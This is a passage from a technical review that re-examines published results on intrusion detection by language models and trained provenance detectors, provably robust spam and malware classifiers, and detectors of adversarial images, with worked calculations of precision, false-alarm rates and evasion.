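Two of the data sets, E3 and E5, come from exercises organised by DARPA, a US military research agency, in which testers attacked monitored computers. The E5 logs are newer and noisier. Sun and colleagues report that mean precision across the models fell from 0.893 on E3 to 0.614 on E5, while the mean false-alarm rate rose from 0.008% to 0.128%.

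The detailed results support the false-alarm figures but not the precision figures. Individual models' scores average 0.83 on E3 and 0.15 on E5, and no model exceeds 0.5 on any E5 log. The averages below come from these individual scores.

| Log | Benign events per attack event, E3 → E5 | Mean precision, E3 → E5 | Mean false-alarm rate, E3 → E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 753 → 4,628 | 0.72 → 0.13 | 0.021% → 0.287% |
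| THEIA | 1,894 → 2,012 | 0.78 → 0.07 | 0.001% → 0.077% |
| TRACE | 26,598 → 20,630 | 1.00 → 0.25 | 0% → 0.016% |

Precision falls when attacks become rarer. This explains part of the change on CADETS but almost none of the change on THEIA, where attacks are about equally rare in both data sets.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus looked similar on the E3 version of CADETS, with precision of 0.774 and 0.786 and false-alarm rates of 0.02% and 0.01%, respectively. On the E5 version, GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate rose to 0.543%, or 5,430 false alarms per million benign events, while Qwen's rose to 0.021%, or 210 per million.

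GPT-4.1 also caught more of the attack. Sun and colleagues do not report detection rates, but they do report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a summary of all four counts. When attacks and alarms are both rare,

MCC ≈ √(precision × detection rate).

GPT-4.1 has a detection rate of about 58% on the E5 version of CADETS, compared with 17% for Qwen. A comparison using only precision and the false-alarm rate would favor Qwen on both.

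Low precision can also make a detector seem worse than it is. On the E5 version of TRACE, seven models had a precision of 0.2, but the published figures imply that each caught all three attack events and raised only 12 false alarms among about 62,000 benign events.

The benchmark does not show how often the models would raise false alarms on a day without an attack, because every window contains one. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these attacks. Sun and colleagues found no sign of this in the outputs and take the poor E5 results as evidence against it. But the models would also do worse on E5 if they had memorized more about E3.

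The decline also affects detectors other than language models. Sun and colleagues quote mean precision for two trained detectors, Orthrus and Velox. Velox fell from 0.85 on E3 to 0.12 on E5, while Orthrus fell from 0.66 to 0.43, so Velox was ahead on E3 but far behind on E5.

### Models that flag too much or too little

The third data set, NodLink, comes from a simulated company network. Sun and colleagues classify models by their false-alarm rates across all three data sets. They call a model "over-sensitive" if its rate averages at least 0.5% or reaches 2% in the worst case, "conservative" if its rate stays below 0.25% on average and below 1% in the worst case, and "balanced" otherwise.

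The published rates are enough to work out the underlying counts for two of the NodLink logs. HW17 has 16 attack events and 465 benign ones, and WIN10 has 136 and 2,275.

| Model | Category | HW17: attack events caught | HW17: false alarms | WIN10: attack events caught | WIN10: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | over-sensitive | 14 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | over-sensitive | 13 | 13 | 26 | 7 |
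| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over-sensitive | 5 | 10 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | over-sensitive by the rule | 13 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | balanced | 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | balanced | 5 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | balanced | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | conservative | 7 | 3 | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | conservative | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 show the two patterns most clearly. On WIN10, almost half of Gemini's alarms were false, while Sonnet 4 raised only one false alarm but missed 131 of the 136 attack events.

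The categories are less informative about the other models because they don't measure detection. DeepSeek is classed as over-sensitive but caught fewer attack events on HW17 than the conservative Opus 4.6. The categories also depend on very few events: nine false alarms on HW17 give a rate of 1.9% and ten give 2.2%, so a single alarm can move a model into the over-sensitive category. GPT-5.2 crosses this threshold, although Sun and colleagues do not list it among the over-sensitive models and elsewhere describe its false-alarm behaviour as comparatively stable.

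### Precise alarms that miss almost everything

Trained detectors can be even more conservative. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested several on four E3 logs and counted the attack processes each one flagged. They set each detector's threshold to its highest score in a benign validation period.

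On CADETS, Velox had a precision of 0.883 but an F1 of only 0.007. Together, these two figures give the detection rate:

detection rate = (precision × F1) / (2 × precision − F1) = 0.0035.

Velox found about 0.35% of the attack processes, or roughly 5 of 1,430. It raised very few alarms, though nearly nine in ten were correct.

On another log, FiveDirections, the AUROC of the four learned detectors ranged from 0.666 to 0.943, but their average precision (AP) was at most 0.007. AP is the mean of a detector's precision at the rank of each attack process. FiveDirections has 26 attack processes and about 224,000 benign ones. With an AUROC of 0.943, an attack process scores higher than 94.3% of benign processes on average, but the other 5.7% amount to nearly 13,000. An analyst working down the ranking would have to check thousands of benign processes to find a handful of malicious ones.

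### When a few alarms are enough

A single correct alarm can expose a whole attack, because an analyst can follow the graph backwards to the break-in and forwards to everything the attacker touched. Velox's five processes could be enough if they include one from each attack. *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, which introduced Velox, measures this coverage with attack detection precision (ADP), the share of attacks with at least one correct alarm, averaged over levels of precision. Velox's ADP on CADETS was 0.870.

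A detector that raises only a few alarms is less useful when the graph has gaps or when the analyst has to remove everything the attacker left behind. In the E3 logs, 12% to 59% of the raw events do not connect two identifiable nodes, so an analyst following the attack from an alarm can lose the trail. The better detector therefore depends on the task. On THEIA, Velox had a slightly higher ADP (0.512) than Theseus (0.469), a larger neural network that Guerra and colleagues built for comparison. But Theseus had an AP of 0.551 and Velox only 0.028, so Theseus would be far more useful for reconstructing the attack.

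Relying on a handful of alarms is also risky because a small change can remove all of them. Orthrus had a mean precision of 0.600 on CADETS over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.548. Three runs with perfect precision and two with zero would produce exactly these figures, so Orthrus probably raised no correct alarm in two of the five runs.

Velox's ADP of 0.870 is also uncertain. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, measured 0.18 on the same log. They corrected an error in Velox's code, used different labels, and scored files and connections as well as processes. They also chose the trained model without using attack labels, whereas Guerra and colleagues chose it by its performance on earlier attacks. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is so large that either one is a weak basis for choosing a detector.

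A detector's reported precision may overstate the share of its alarms that are on attack nodes. Moon and colleagues re-examined 994 alarms from ThreaTrace, another provenance-based detector, which had a precision of 93.8% under its own scoring rule. That rule counts attack nodes within two steps of an alarm as detected and ignores false alarms within two steps of an attack node. Only seven of the 994 alarms were on nodes that ThreaTrace's own labels mark as part of an attack, a precision of 0.7%.

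### A list of familiar programs

Guerra and colleagues also tested an allowlist, which flags any process whose program name or file path did not appear in the training data. This simple rule had the highest F1 and MCC on all four logs. It found 40 of 67 attack processes on THEIA with 186 false alarms, and 40 of 49 on TRACE with 660. But it found only about 15 of 1,430 on CADETS and one of 26 on FiveDirections, so it ranked first on those two logs mostly because the other detectors found so little.

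The allowlist's lead over Theseus on THEIA depends on Theseus's threshold. When Guerra and colleagues lowered that threshold to 60% of its original value, Theseus's F1 rose from 0.251 to 0.623, well above the allowlist's 0.273, and it still raised fewer false alarms than the allowlist. But they found this setting using the test data, so an operator could not have known to choose it.

An attacker can evade the allowlist by using only programs that are already on the computer. The allowlist's results are therefore better evidence that these attacks were easy to recognise by name than that an allowlist is a good defence. If a learned detector cannot beat the allowlist, its extra complexity has no demonstrated benefit.

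### When normal activity changes

A threshold set to the highest benign validation score seems cautious, but it leaves the false-alarm rate to the amount of validation data. If N validation scores and M later benign scores come from the same distribution, the expected number of false alarms is

M / (N + 1).

Halving the validation data therefore roughly doubles the false alarms. When Moon and colleagues kept only part of one detector's validation data, the median number of false alarms on CADETS rose from 2 to 464, although the model and the test scores did not change.

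The formula no longer holds when normal activity changes, a shift called concept drift. *METANOIA* (2025) lists new software and a change of work environment as typical causes. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied drift on a real user's computer, where unfamiliar file names, commands and addresses appeared every day. They trained five detectors on one day of activity and tested them on the following week, which contained no attacks. Orthrus flagged less than 1% of benign items and Kairos less than 12%, but Magic, Flash and NodLink each flagged more than 23%.

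Xiao and colleagues also tested the detectors on an attack on an isolated test computer. They trained the detectors first on data from that computer, then on data from a real user's computer.

| Detector | AUROC, same computer | AUROC, other computer | False-alarm rate, same computer | False-alarm rate, other computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus | 0.968 | 0.835 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Kairos | 0.944 | 0.552 | 12.0% | 4.1% |
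| Flash | 0.900 | 0.263 | 4.8% | 83.1% |
| NodLink | 0.784 | 0.808 | 35.8% | 19.0% |
| Magic | 0.738 | 0.537 | 45.1% | 55.3% |

Orthrus and Kairos had nearly the same AUROC on the same computer, but Orthrus caught one of the 44 attack nodes with about three false alarms, while Kairos caught 42 with 2,821 false alarms. On the other computer's data, Kairos fell almost to chance, while Orthrus kept most of its ability to rank attacks above normal activity. Orthrus also had the steadiest false-alarm rate, but it still caught only about two of the 44 attack nodes, too few for that steadiness to be of much use.

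Xiao and colleagues attribute the weaker detection to the user's more varied activity, which included downloads and network connections like the attacker's. This does not explain why Flash flagged 83% of benign nodes.

To reduce false alarms, Xiao and colleagues grouped similar processes and dismissed those that occurred often. On the computer with changing activity, this lowered NodLink's false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 10%. Analysts could also check one process per group, which cut their work by about two thirds. But that test included no attack, so it could not show whether the filter also dismisses real attacks. In a cryptocurrency-mining attack they studied separately, NodLink correctly flagged 27,329 nodes that came from only 112 distinct entities, because the same programs ran repeatedly. A filter that dismisses frequent activity might have hidden much of that attack.

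## Spam and malware classifiers with proven limits on their response

A test of a detector's response covers only the inputs tried. The intrusion classifiers performed worse as attackers gained more freedom, but a better search might have found a steeper decline. The alternative is to decide in advance how the score may respond, then train a detector that provably stays within those limits on every possible input. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, did this for five response properties. Their classifiers detect spam on Twitter and cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

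### Evasion by adding harmless content

Suppose a detector scores programs by the formula

score = 2 × mining calls − 0.5 × ordinary libraries,

and raises an alarm at 4 or more. A program with three mining calls scores 6. Its author adds five ordinary libraries, which brings the score to 3.5, and the program passes. It still mines as much as before.

A detector whose score never falls when a program gains content cannot be evaded this way. The simplest such detector drops the second term, so the program scores 6 however many libraries it has. But the libraries also helped identify legitimate programs. A legitimate benchmarking tool with the same three calls and ten libraries used to score 1 and now scores 6, which causes a false alarm.

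A compromise is to cap the deduction for libraries at 1 point. Every program that scores at least 5 without libraries then stays above the threshold, including the one with three mining calls. A legitimate program with two mining calls and two libraries scores 3 and passes, but malware with two mining calls could also pass by adding libraries.

### The five properties

Chen and colleagues write F(x) for the score of an input x and raise an alarm when F(x) ≥ 0. A function g converts the score to a confidence between 0 and 1. With the usual choice, g(F) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)), a score of 0 means 50% confidence and a score of 3.9 means 98%. Each property applies to every possible pair of inputs x and x′, such as a spam account before and after its owner disguises it.

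Monotonicity concerns a chosen feature j. If x′ has a higher value of that feature and is otherwise identical to x, then

F(x) ≤ F(x′).

This rules out disguises that only add content, such as harmless text in a malicious PDF. The defender needs to know which direction of change in a feature is more suspicious or more expensive for the attacker. Spammers follow many accounts in the hope of being followed back, so the score may only rise with the number of accounts followed. Followers cost money, so the score may only fall as their number grows. Chen and colleagues checked such costs in 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Prices rose with the number of followers, and accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names.

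Stability limits the influence of a feature that an attacker can set to any value. If x and x′ differ only in that feature, then

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c,

where c is a constant that the defender chooses. Chen and colleagues call such features low-cost. For spam accounts they list eight, including the length of the profile description and the share of tweets with links, which a spammer can change just by writing differently.

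High confidence protects only the clearest detections. If g(F(x)) ≥ 0.98 and x′ differs from x only in low-cost features, then

F(x′) ≥ 0.

A cryptojacking page may call a well-known hash function, for example, and its author can hide this by renaming the function. The property allows this clue to decide borderline cases, but removing it must not turn a page classified as malicious with high confidence into a benign one. In the spam experiments, the property covers attackers who change any one low-cost feature, but not those who change several.

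Redundancy extends this protection to groups of low-cost features. An input detected with at least 98% confidence must still be detected after any changes to these features that leave at least one group untouched. Chen and colleagues sorted the eight features of spam accounts into four pairs that measure related things, such as total tweets and daily tweets, and required redundancy between any two pairs. A spammer whose account is detected with that confidence therefore cannot evade detection by changing only the two features in one pair.

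The small neighbourhood property covers slight changes to many features at once, like those that FGSM makes. If no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, then

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c·ε.

It requires less knowledge of the attacker than the other four, because the defender only has to know how much each feature normally varies.

### Training with counterexamples

The classifier is a list of rules that each add a number to the score. One rule might add −1.99 if a page does not use WebAssembly (a technology for running fast code in a browser) and has at most one web worker, a background task. Any decision tree can be written as such a list, with one rule for each of its end points. Training then repeats the following steps:

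1. Ordinary boosting adds a tree that improves accuracy, without regard to the required properties.
2. A solver searches for a counterexample, which is a pair of inputs that violates a property. It represents every comparison in the rules as a yes-or-no variable, once for x and once for x′. If no combination of values violates the property, the property is proven.
3. If there is a counterexample, the program turns it into a constraint on the numbers that the rules add.
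4. The program retrains the classifier for one pass through the data while enforcing all the constraints so far. For this step, it temporarily replaces the abrupt rules with smooth approximations, so that it can follow a gradient.
5. The solver checks the new classifier. Once it finds no more violations, boosting adds the next tree.

In one example, a page with WebAssembly and one web worker scores higher than the same page with three workers, which violates monotonicity. If the first page's rules add up to R₁ and the second's to R₂, the new constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂. It also covers every other pair of pages that trigger the same rules, so one constraint can remove many counterexamples.

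This method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, comes from research on writing programs automatically. It can fail to find a classifier if the constraints contradict one another, but any classifier it returns has the required properties. Chen and colleagues found such a classifier in every experiment they report.

### What the properties cost

The experiments used 4,000 web pages for cryptojacking detection, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 links posted on Twitter. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

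| Required property | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 100% / 0.3% | 87.0% / 2.3% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
| Monotonicity | 100% / 0.3% | 83.2% / 3.2% | 96.3% / 3.5% |
| Stability | 100% / 0.3% | 86.0% / 2.1% | 92.9% / 3.3% |
| High confidence | 100% / 0.3% | 86.1% / 2.6% | 97.6% / 5.4% |
| Redundancy | not required | 85.5% / 3.2% | not required |
| Small neighbourhood | 100% / 0.3% | 83.9% / 2.5% | 97.1% / 2.8% |
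| All of the above | 100% / 3.2% | 81.6% / 2.4% | not reported |

Chen and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest. This is fair for the spam accounts, where all five properties together lowered the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points. It is less fair for cryptojacking and spam links, where false alarms matter most. Combining the properties multiplied false alarms by about ten for cryptojacking, and the high confidence property more than tripled them for spam links.

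Some of the loss in detection performance comes from the training method. XGBoost with its built-in monotonicity option detected 86.7% of spam accounts with 2.7% false alarms, and 99.4% of spam links with 1.7%. Monotonicity itself therefore barely reduced performance on these data, and a defender who needs only that property has little reason to use the slower method. That method took a median of 25 minutes to train for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost.

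The method is more useful for properties that XGBoost cannot enforce. Leaving out low-cost features, as a worried defender might, reduced the detection rate on spam links to 79.9% and AUROC to 0.961. The classifier with the high confidence property used those features and reached 97.6% and 0.986.

### How tight the limits are

A proven limit can still be too loose to stop an attack. The stability limit for spam accounts was c = 8, so changing a single low-cost feature could move the score from +4 to −4, lowering the confidence that an account is spam from 98% to 2%. The solver confirmed that the classifier with this limit lacked the high confidence property.

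Tightening the limit to c = 2 kept performance acceptable, with a detection rate of 83.3% instead of 86.0% and a false-alarm rate of 2.9% instead of 2.1%. At that limit, every account with a score of at least 2 (about 88% confidence) stays above the threshold even if one low-cost feature changes.

A very tight stability limit can make another property meaningless. For cryptojacking, all seven features had a stability limit of 0.1, so the scores of any two pages can differ by at most 0.7. Harmless pages have to score below zero, so no page can reach 0.7, which corresponds to 67% confidence. The classifier with this limit passed the check for high confidence only because no page can reach 98% confidence.

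### Guarantees and measured robustness

Most earlier work measured local robustness by reporting the share of test inputs x for which every x′ within a distance ε gets the same label. A global guarantee holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the test set. Chen and colleagues consider this essential in security, where the data drift over time and attackers can choose unusual inputs.

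They attacked neural networks that other software had trained to have local versions of the same properties. They left out their own classifiers because no attack covered by a proven property can succeed. PGD found violations in all of these networks for spam links and in most of the others. Where it found none, they recorded the property as unknown, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

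The guarantee limits how the score changes but does not make the score correct. A detector that gives every input the same score has all five properties but is useless. Evaluators must still measure the detection rate, which can fall when the data change even while the guarantee holds. Chen and colleagues split all three data sets at random instead of by date, so their detection rates do not show how well the classifiers would do on later spam.

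*Beyond Robustness* (2021) argues that global properties are "sound yet overly conservative" because they ignore which inputs actually occur. It proposes a measure called resilience that accounts for the data distribution. This objection is strong for natural variation, where a detector may lose accuracy to prevent errors on inputs that never occur, but weaker for attacks, because the attacker chooses which inputs occur.

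*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses randomized smoothing to certify that a malware detector's verdict on a given program will stay the same if changes to the program are within a certain radius. The certificate doesn't cover larger changes. This is a serious limitation for malware, because attackers can add as much as they like to a disguised program when users don't look at its code.

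### When the property misses the attack

A guarantee covers only the kinds of attack that the defender has described. Many features of spam accounts change together. For example, a spammer who posts hundreds of harmless tweets raises the total and daily number of tweets and lowers both the share with links and the share that mention other users. These features belong to three different pairs, so neither high confidence nor redundancy covers this simple attack. Monotonicity does not prevent it either, because it allows the score to fall when the share of tweets with links falls.

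The defender can add a property that covers the new disguise, since the training method accepts many kinds of requirements, including any linear limit on the scores. But the defender has to think of the disguise first, and costs can change. If followers became cheap, the proof that more followers never raise the score would still hold, but it would no longer make evasion expensive.

The choice of features matters just as much. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove that a detector is robust if the attacker's changes never lower any feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. They also prove that every robust detector can be rewritten in this form by transforming its features. However, that proof uses the robust detector's own scores to define the transformation, so it does not show how to build a robust detector.

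Many common features fail the first condition. If 10 of a program's 100 bytes have a certain value, their share is 10%. An attacker who adds 100 bytes with other values halves that share without removing anything, while the count stays at 10. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes such shares.

Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER with 40 features they chose because they are hard for an attacker to reduce. They ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught, limited each attack to 60 seconds, and counted the samples that no attack could disguise.

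| Detector | AUROC, EMBER | Samples still caught | AUROC, 40 features | Samples still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0% | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.927 | 73.5% | 0.762 | 100% |
| Random forest | 0.962 | 81.0% | 0.946 | 98.5% |

On EMBER, monotonicity reduced AUROC without making the trees harder to evade. On the 40 features, it gave full protection, but AUROC fell to 0.762, and the ordinary random forest did almost as well under attack. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the forest, and these figures support that choice. However, the test used fixed attacks with a short time limit. Only three of the 200 samples evaded the forest, but an attacker with more time or knowledge might do much better. The monotone trees' protection does not depend on the attacker's effort, provided that attackers cannot reduce any of the 40 features.

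Attackers can also substitute one piece of code for another, such as the Windows function CreateFile for CreateFileEx. This lowers one count and raises the other but leaves their sum unchanged. ERDALT, a neural network by Gimenez and colleagues, learns such sums from examples of attacks and feeds them into a monotone classifier. It kept catching 96.0% of samples, compared with 71.5% for a monotone network without the sums, and had an AUROC of 0.930. It learned from 1,033 examples, so its protection is guaranteed only if they include every kind of change attackers can make.

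### Monotone detectors for Android malware

Monotone malware detectors used to lose a lot of accuracy. In 2018, Inigo Incer and colleagues trained monotone trees on Windows programs and reported that the detection rate fell by about 13%. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reduced this loss with MalSets, a detector for Android apps.

MalSets treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A neural network converts each string into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest number that any string produces. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima, and no weight is negative. If S is the app's set of strings and o is whatever the attacker adds, then

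F(S ∪ o) ≥ F(S),

because adding strings can raise a maximum but never lower it. In detectors that add up the contributions of all strings, harmless strings can cancel suspicious ones, as the libraries did in the mining example.

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. The table shows F1 without an attack and the share of detected malware that an attacker with full knowledge could disguise.

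| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.305 | 0.236 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 100% | 0% |
| Standard neural network | 0.375 | 0.131 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets design | 0.481 | 0.384 | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the mathematics, so the attacks only confirmed that the software worked as intended. The F1 scores are more informative. Monotone MalSets lost a fifth of its F1 but still did slightly better than the ordinary linear, tree and neural detectors in the table. All the F1 scores are low, partly because malware changed over the test period.

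Making only part of a model monotone can be the worst choice. When Herzog and colleagues made only the last layer of the standard neural network monotone, F1 fell to 0.175 and the attacker still evaded it every time, because added strings could lower the values entering that layer.

MalSets loses less partly because it reads every string, while the other detectors read only 10,000 strings that their developers selected in advance. If a harmless app contains every string that a monotone detector can read in a malicious app, the detector has to score the harmless app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware with the 10,000 strings but only 3% with all strings.

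Whether the guarantee is worthwhile depends on how often attackers disguise their apps. Herzog and colleagues also simulated an attacker who disguised every malicious app, while analysts labelled some of the disguised apps for the monthly updates. Monotone MalSets stayed at 0.384. The ordinary version, which learned from the attacks, scored 0.367 when the attacker stopped as soon as an app passed, and 0.303 when the attacker continued until the app looked harmless enough to avoid being selected for labelling. Monotonicity raised the score by 0.017 or 0.081 when every malicious app was disguised, but lowered it by 0.097 when none were.

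The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker can still lower the score by hiding or removing suspicious strings, although doing so without breaking the malware is harder. Attackers could also publish harmless apps full of suspicious strings, so that later training gives those strings less weight. Herzog and colleagues leave this attack, known as data poisoning, to future work.

### Checking larger models

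The classifiers that Chen and colleagues verified had at most ten small trees and 25 features. Large neural networks are much harder to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness. For networks with smooth, S-shaped units, the problem is at least as hard as deciding general statements about all real numbers. According to the study, this is why existing tools either handle only simpler networks or leave some cases undecided.

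Models made of separate parts can be much easier to verify. For example, a sum of trees is monotone if every tree is monotone. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applied this to a 100-tree model that predicts sideways ground movement in earthquakes. Checking the whole model took 480 seconds, while checking each tree took less than one second. Chen and colleagues used the same shortcut to speed up training for monotonicity and stability. However, the shortcut can reject a monotone model if some of its trees are not monotone.

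MalSets needs no check for monotonicity, whatever its size, because its design makes it monotone for any weights it learns. A defender can also build in high confidence and redundancy by capping the influence of low-cost features, as in the mining example. A network of any size scores the high-cost features, and each group of low-cost features adds a separate term that can vary by at most 3.8 points. Changing one group then cannot bring a detection with 98% confidence (a score of about 3.9) below the threshold. In the spam experiments, neither property had to withstand changes to more than one group. However, this design may lose accuracy because it cannot learn how low-cost features in one group combine with the other features.

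Counterexamples are also useful without a proof. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes detection rules and a checker returns the cases they misclassify. The rules caught 81.5% of attacks on 281 known vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms on 281 harmless communications. With so few harmless examples, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. The system checks its rules only against recorded traffic, so an attacker who rewrites an attack may get past them.

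## Image detectors whose scores move the wrong way under attack

A monotone malware detector's score cannot fall when an attacker adds content. Image detectors rarely have such a guarantee, and an attack can make altered images score as more normal than clean ones. Two simple image detectors perform almost equally well on clean images but respond to the same attack in opposite ways.

### Confidence and consistency

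An image classifier gives each possible label a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence. One detector flags an image when this confidence is low. The other alters each image slightly and flags it if the most probable label changes.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, compared the two. Their consistency check makes six copies of an image. One is rotated by 2°, one is 10% brighter, one has 10% more contrast, and the others are slightly noisy, slightly blurred or compressed as a JPEG. If S is the share of copies that keep the original label and D is the average change in confidence, then

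consistency = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − D).

If five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, consistency is 0.89. Images with low consistency are suspicious.

### Mistakes on clean images

Kalita and Singh first tested each score on clean images, without any attack. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates images the classifier labels wrongly from those it labels correctly.

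Confidence did better than consistency in every family of classifiers. The average gap in AUROC was largest, at 0.087, in a mixed set of 13 networks. It was smallest for 14 networks that other developers had trained entirely on CIFAR-10, where confidence had an AUROC of 0.920 and consistency 0.904. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

The reason is that the two scores mostly measure the same thing. Suppose the logits are 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". The answer can change to "dog" only if an alteration makes "dog" gain at least 2 points on "cat". This lead of 2 points is the margin. In general, if Δ is the list of changes in the logits, the answer can change only if

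margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖.

The classifier's ordinary output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if altering the image moves the logits more for wrong answers than for right answers with the same margin. On clean images it barely did. The size of the movement identified mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

This conclusion is well supported, because the comparison covered 201 evaluations and many kinds of network, but the design has some weaknesses. Kalita and Singh ran each of the 14 CIFAR-10 networks three times with different images and noise but did not retrain them, so the runs do not show how much the results depend on training. They also used a vision-language model, not people, to check that the alterations left the subject of an image recognisable. On a set of small retinal scans, the 2° rotation changed nothing, so one of the six copies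 added no information.

The retinal scans also show that a consistent answer can be wrong. One network was right on only 63% of the scans, but 91% of its answers stayed the same when the scans were altered. A distribution shift partly explains the errors, because the four diagnoses were equally common in the test set but not in the training set. Drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, were rare in training, and the network recognised only 12% of the scans with them. Its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers.

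### An attack that raises confidence

Kalita and Singh then attacked the 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. The attack was non-adaptive, meaning it was designed to fool the classifier without taking the detectors into account. A budget of 2/255 means each colour value can change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones.

| Basis of the score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
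|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six copies | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noisy copy only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Feature movement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The last two rows use features, the numbers a network computes internally before it produces the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Feature movement measures how far an image's features shift when the image is altered.

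An AUROC below 0.5 means attacked images usually look more normal to the detector than clean ones, and at a budget of 8/255 they nearly always do. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because the detector would then flag mostly clean images.

Confidence rises because PGD continues after the classifier has made a mistake. The attack maximises the loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gives the true label. Suppose the true label is "cat" and the attack has reached 55% "dog" and 40% "cat". The answer is already wrong, but the loss is only 0.9. If the attack continues until "cat" has a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, and the classifier may be 99% confident in "dog". A larger budget lets the attack raise confidence further, so the AUROC keeps falling.

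Reversing the detector so that it flags very high confidence would catch most of these images. But it would also flag the clean images on which the classifier is most confident, and it would fail against an attacker who stops earlier. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence against both PGD and DeepFool, an attack that seeks the smallest change needed to alter the label. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.44 against PGD and 0.87 against DeepFool. The direction a score moves therefore depends on the attack as well as the detector.

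Consistency works better against PGD because the attack depends on a precise pattern of small changes, which blurring and compression partly remove. Adding noise does not remove the pattern, which probably explains why the noisy copy alone did badly. The full check does worse at larger budgets, presumably because the attack then pushes images so far into the wrong category that a mild alteration no longer returns them to the right one.

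Blurring also helps with ordinary noise. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, a consistency score based only on the blurred copy detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. This advantage is hard to use in practice. When Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence, the gain on noisy images was 0.13 if they fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same noise, but only 0.009 if they used clean images.

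They also used the margin to certify images in advance. They calculated a threshold from unlabelled clean images, then certified every new image whose margin exceeded it. At the 5% setting, the chance that an image is certified and still changes its label under one of the six alterations is at most 5%, and this limit held in all 84 runs. The guarantee requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images, so it doesn't cover an attack. An attack that inflates the margin could even help a wrongly labelled image get certified.

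### An attacker who knows about the check

An adaptive attacker would try to make the wrong answer stable under the alterations. Kalita and Singh simulated this on four networks by adding a penalty to the attack for answers that change. The penalty's weight, λ, sets how much the attack favors consistency over its original objective.

| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of consistency |
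|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With λ = 5, consistency also moves in the wrong direction, but few attacks still fool the classifier. Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this one form of attack, the attacker can fool the classifier or stay stable, but rarely both. They did not test stronger forms and do not claim that the check is robust.

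The trade-off may come partly from the design of the attack. At the start, the classifier usually gives the image its true label, so a heavy penalty for instability makes that label more stable and keeps it from changing. An attack that added the penalty only after the label had changed would avoid this problem.

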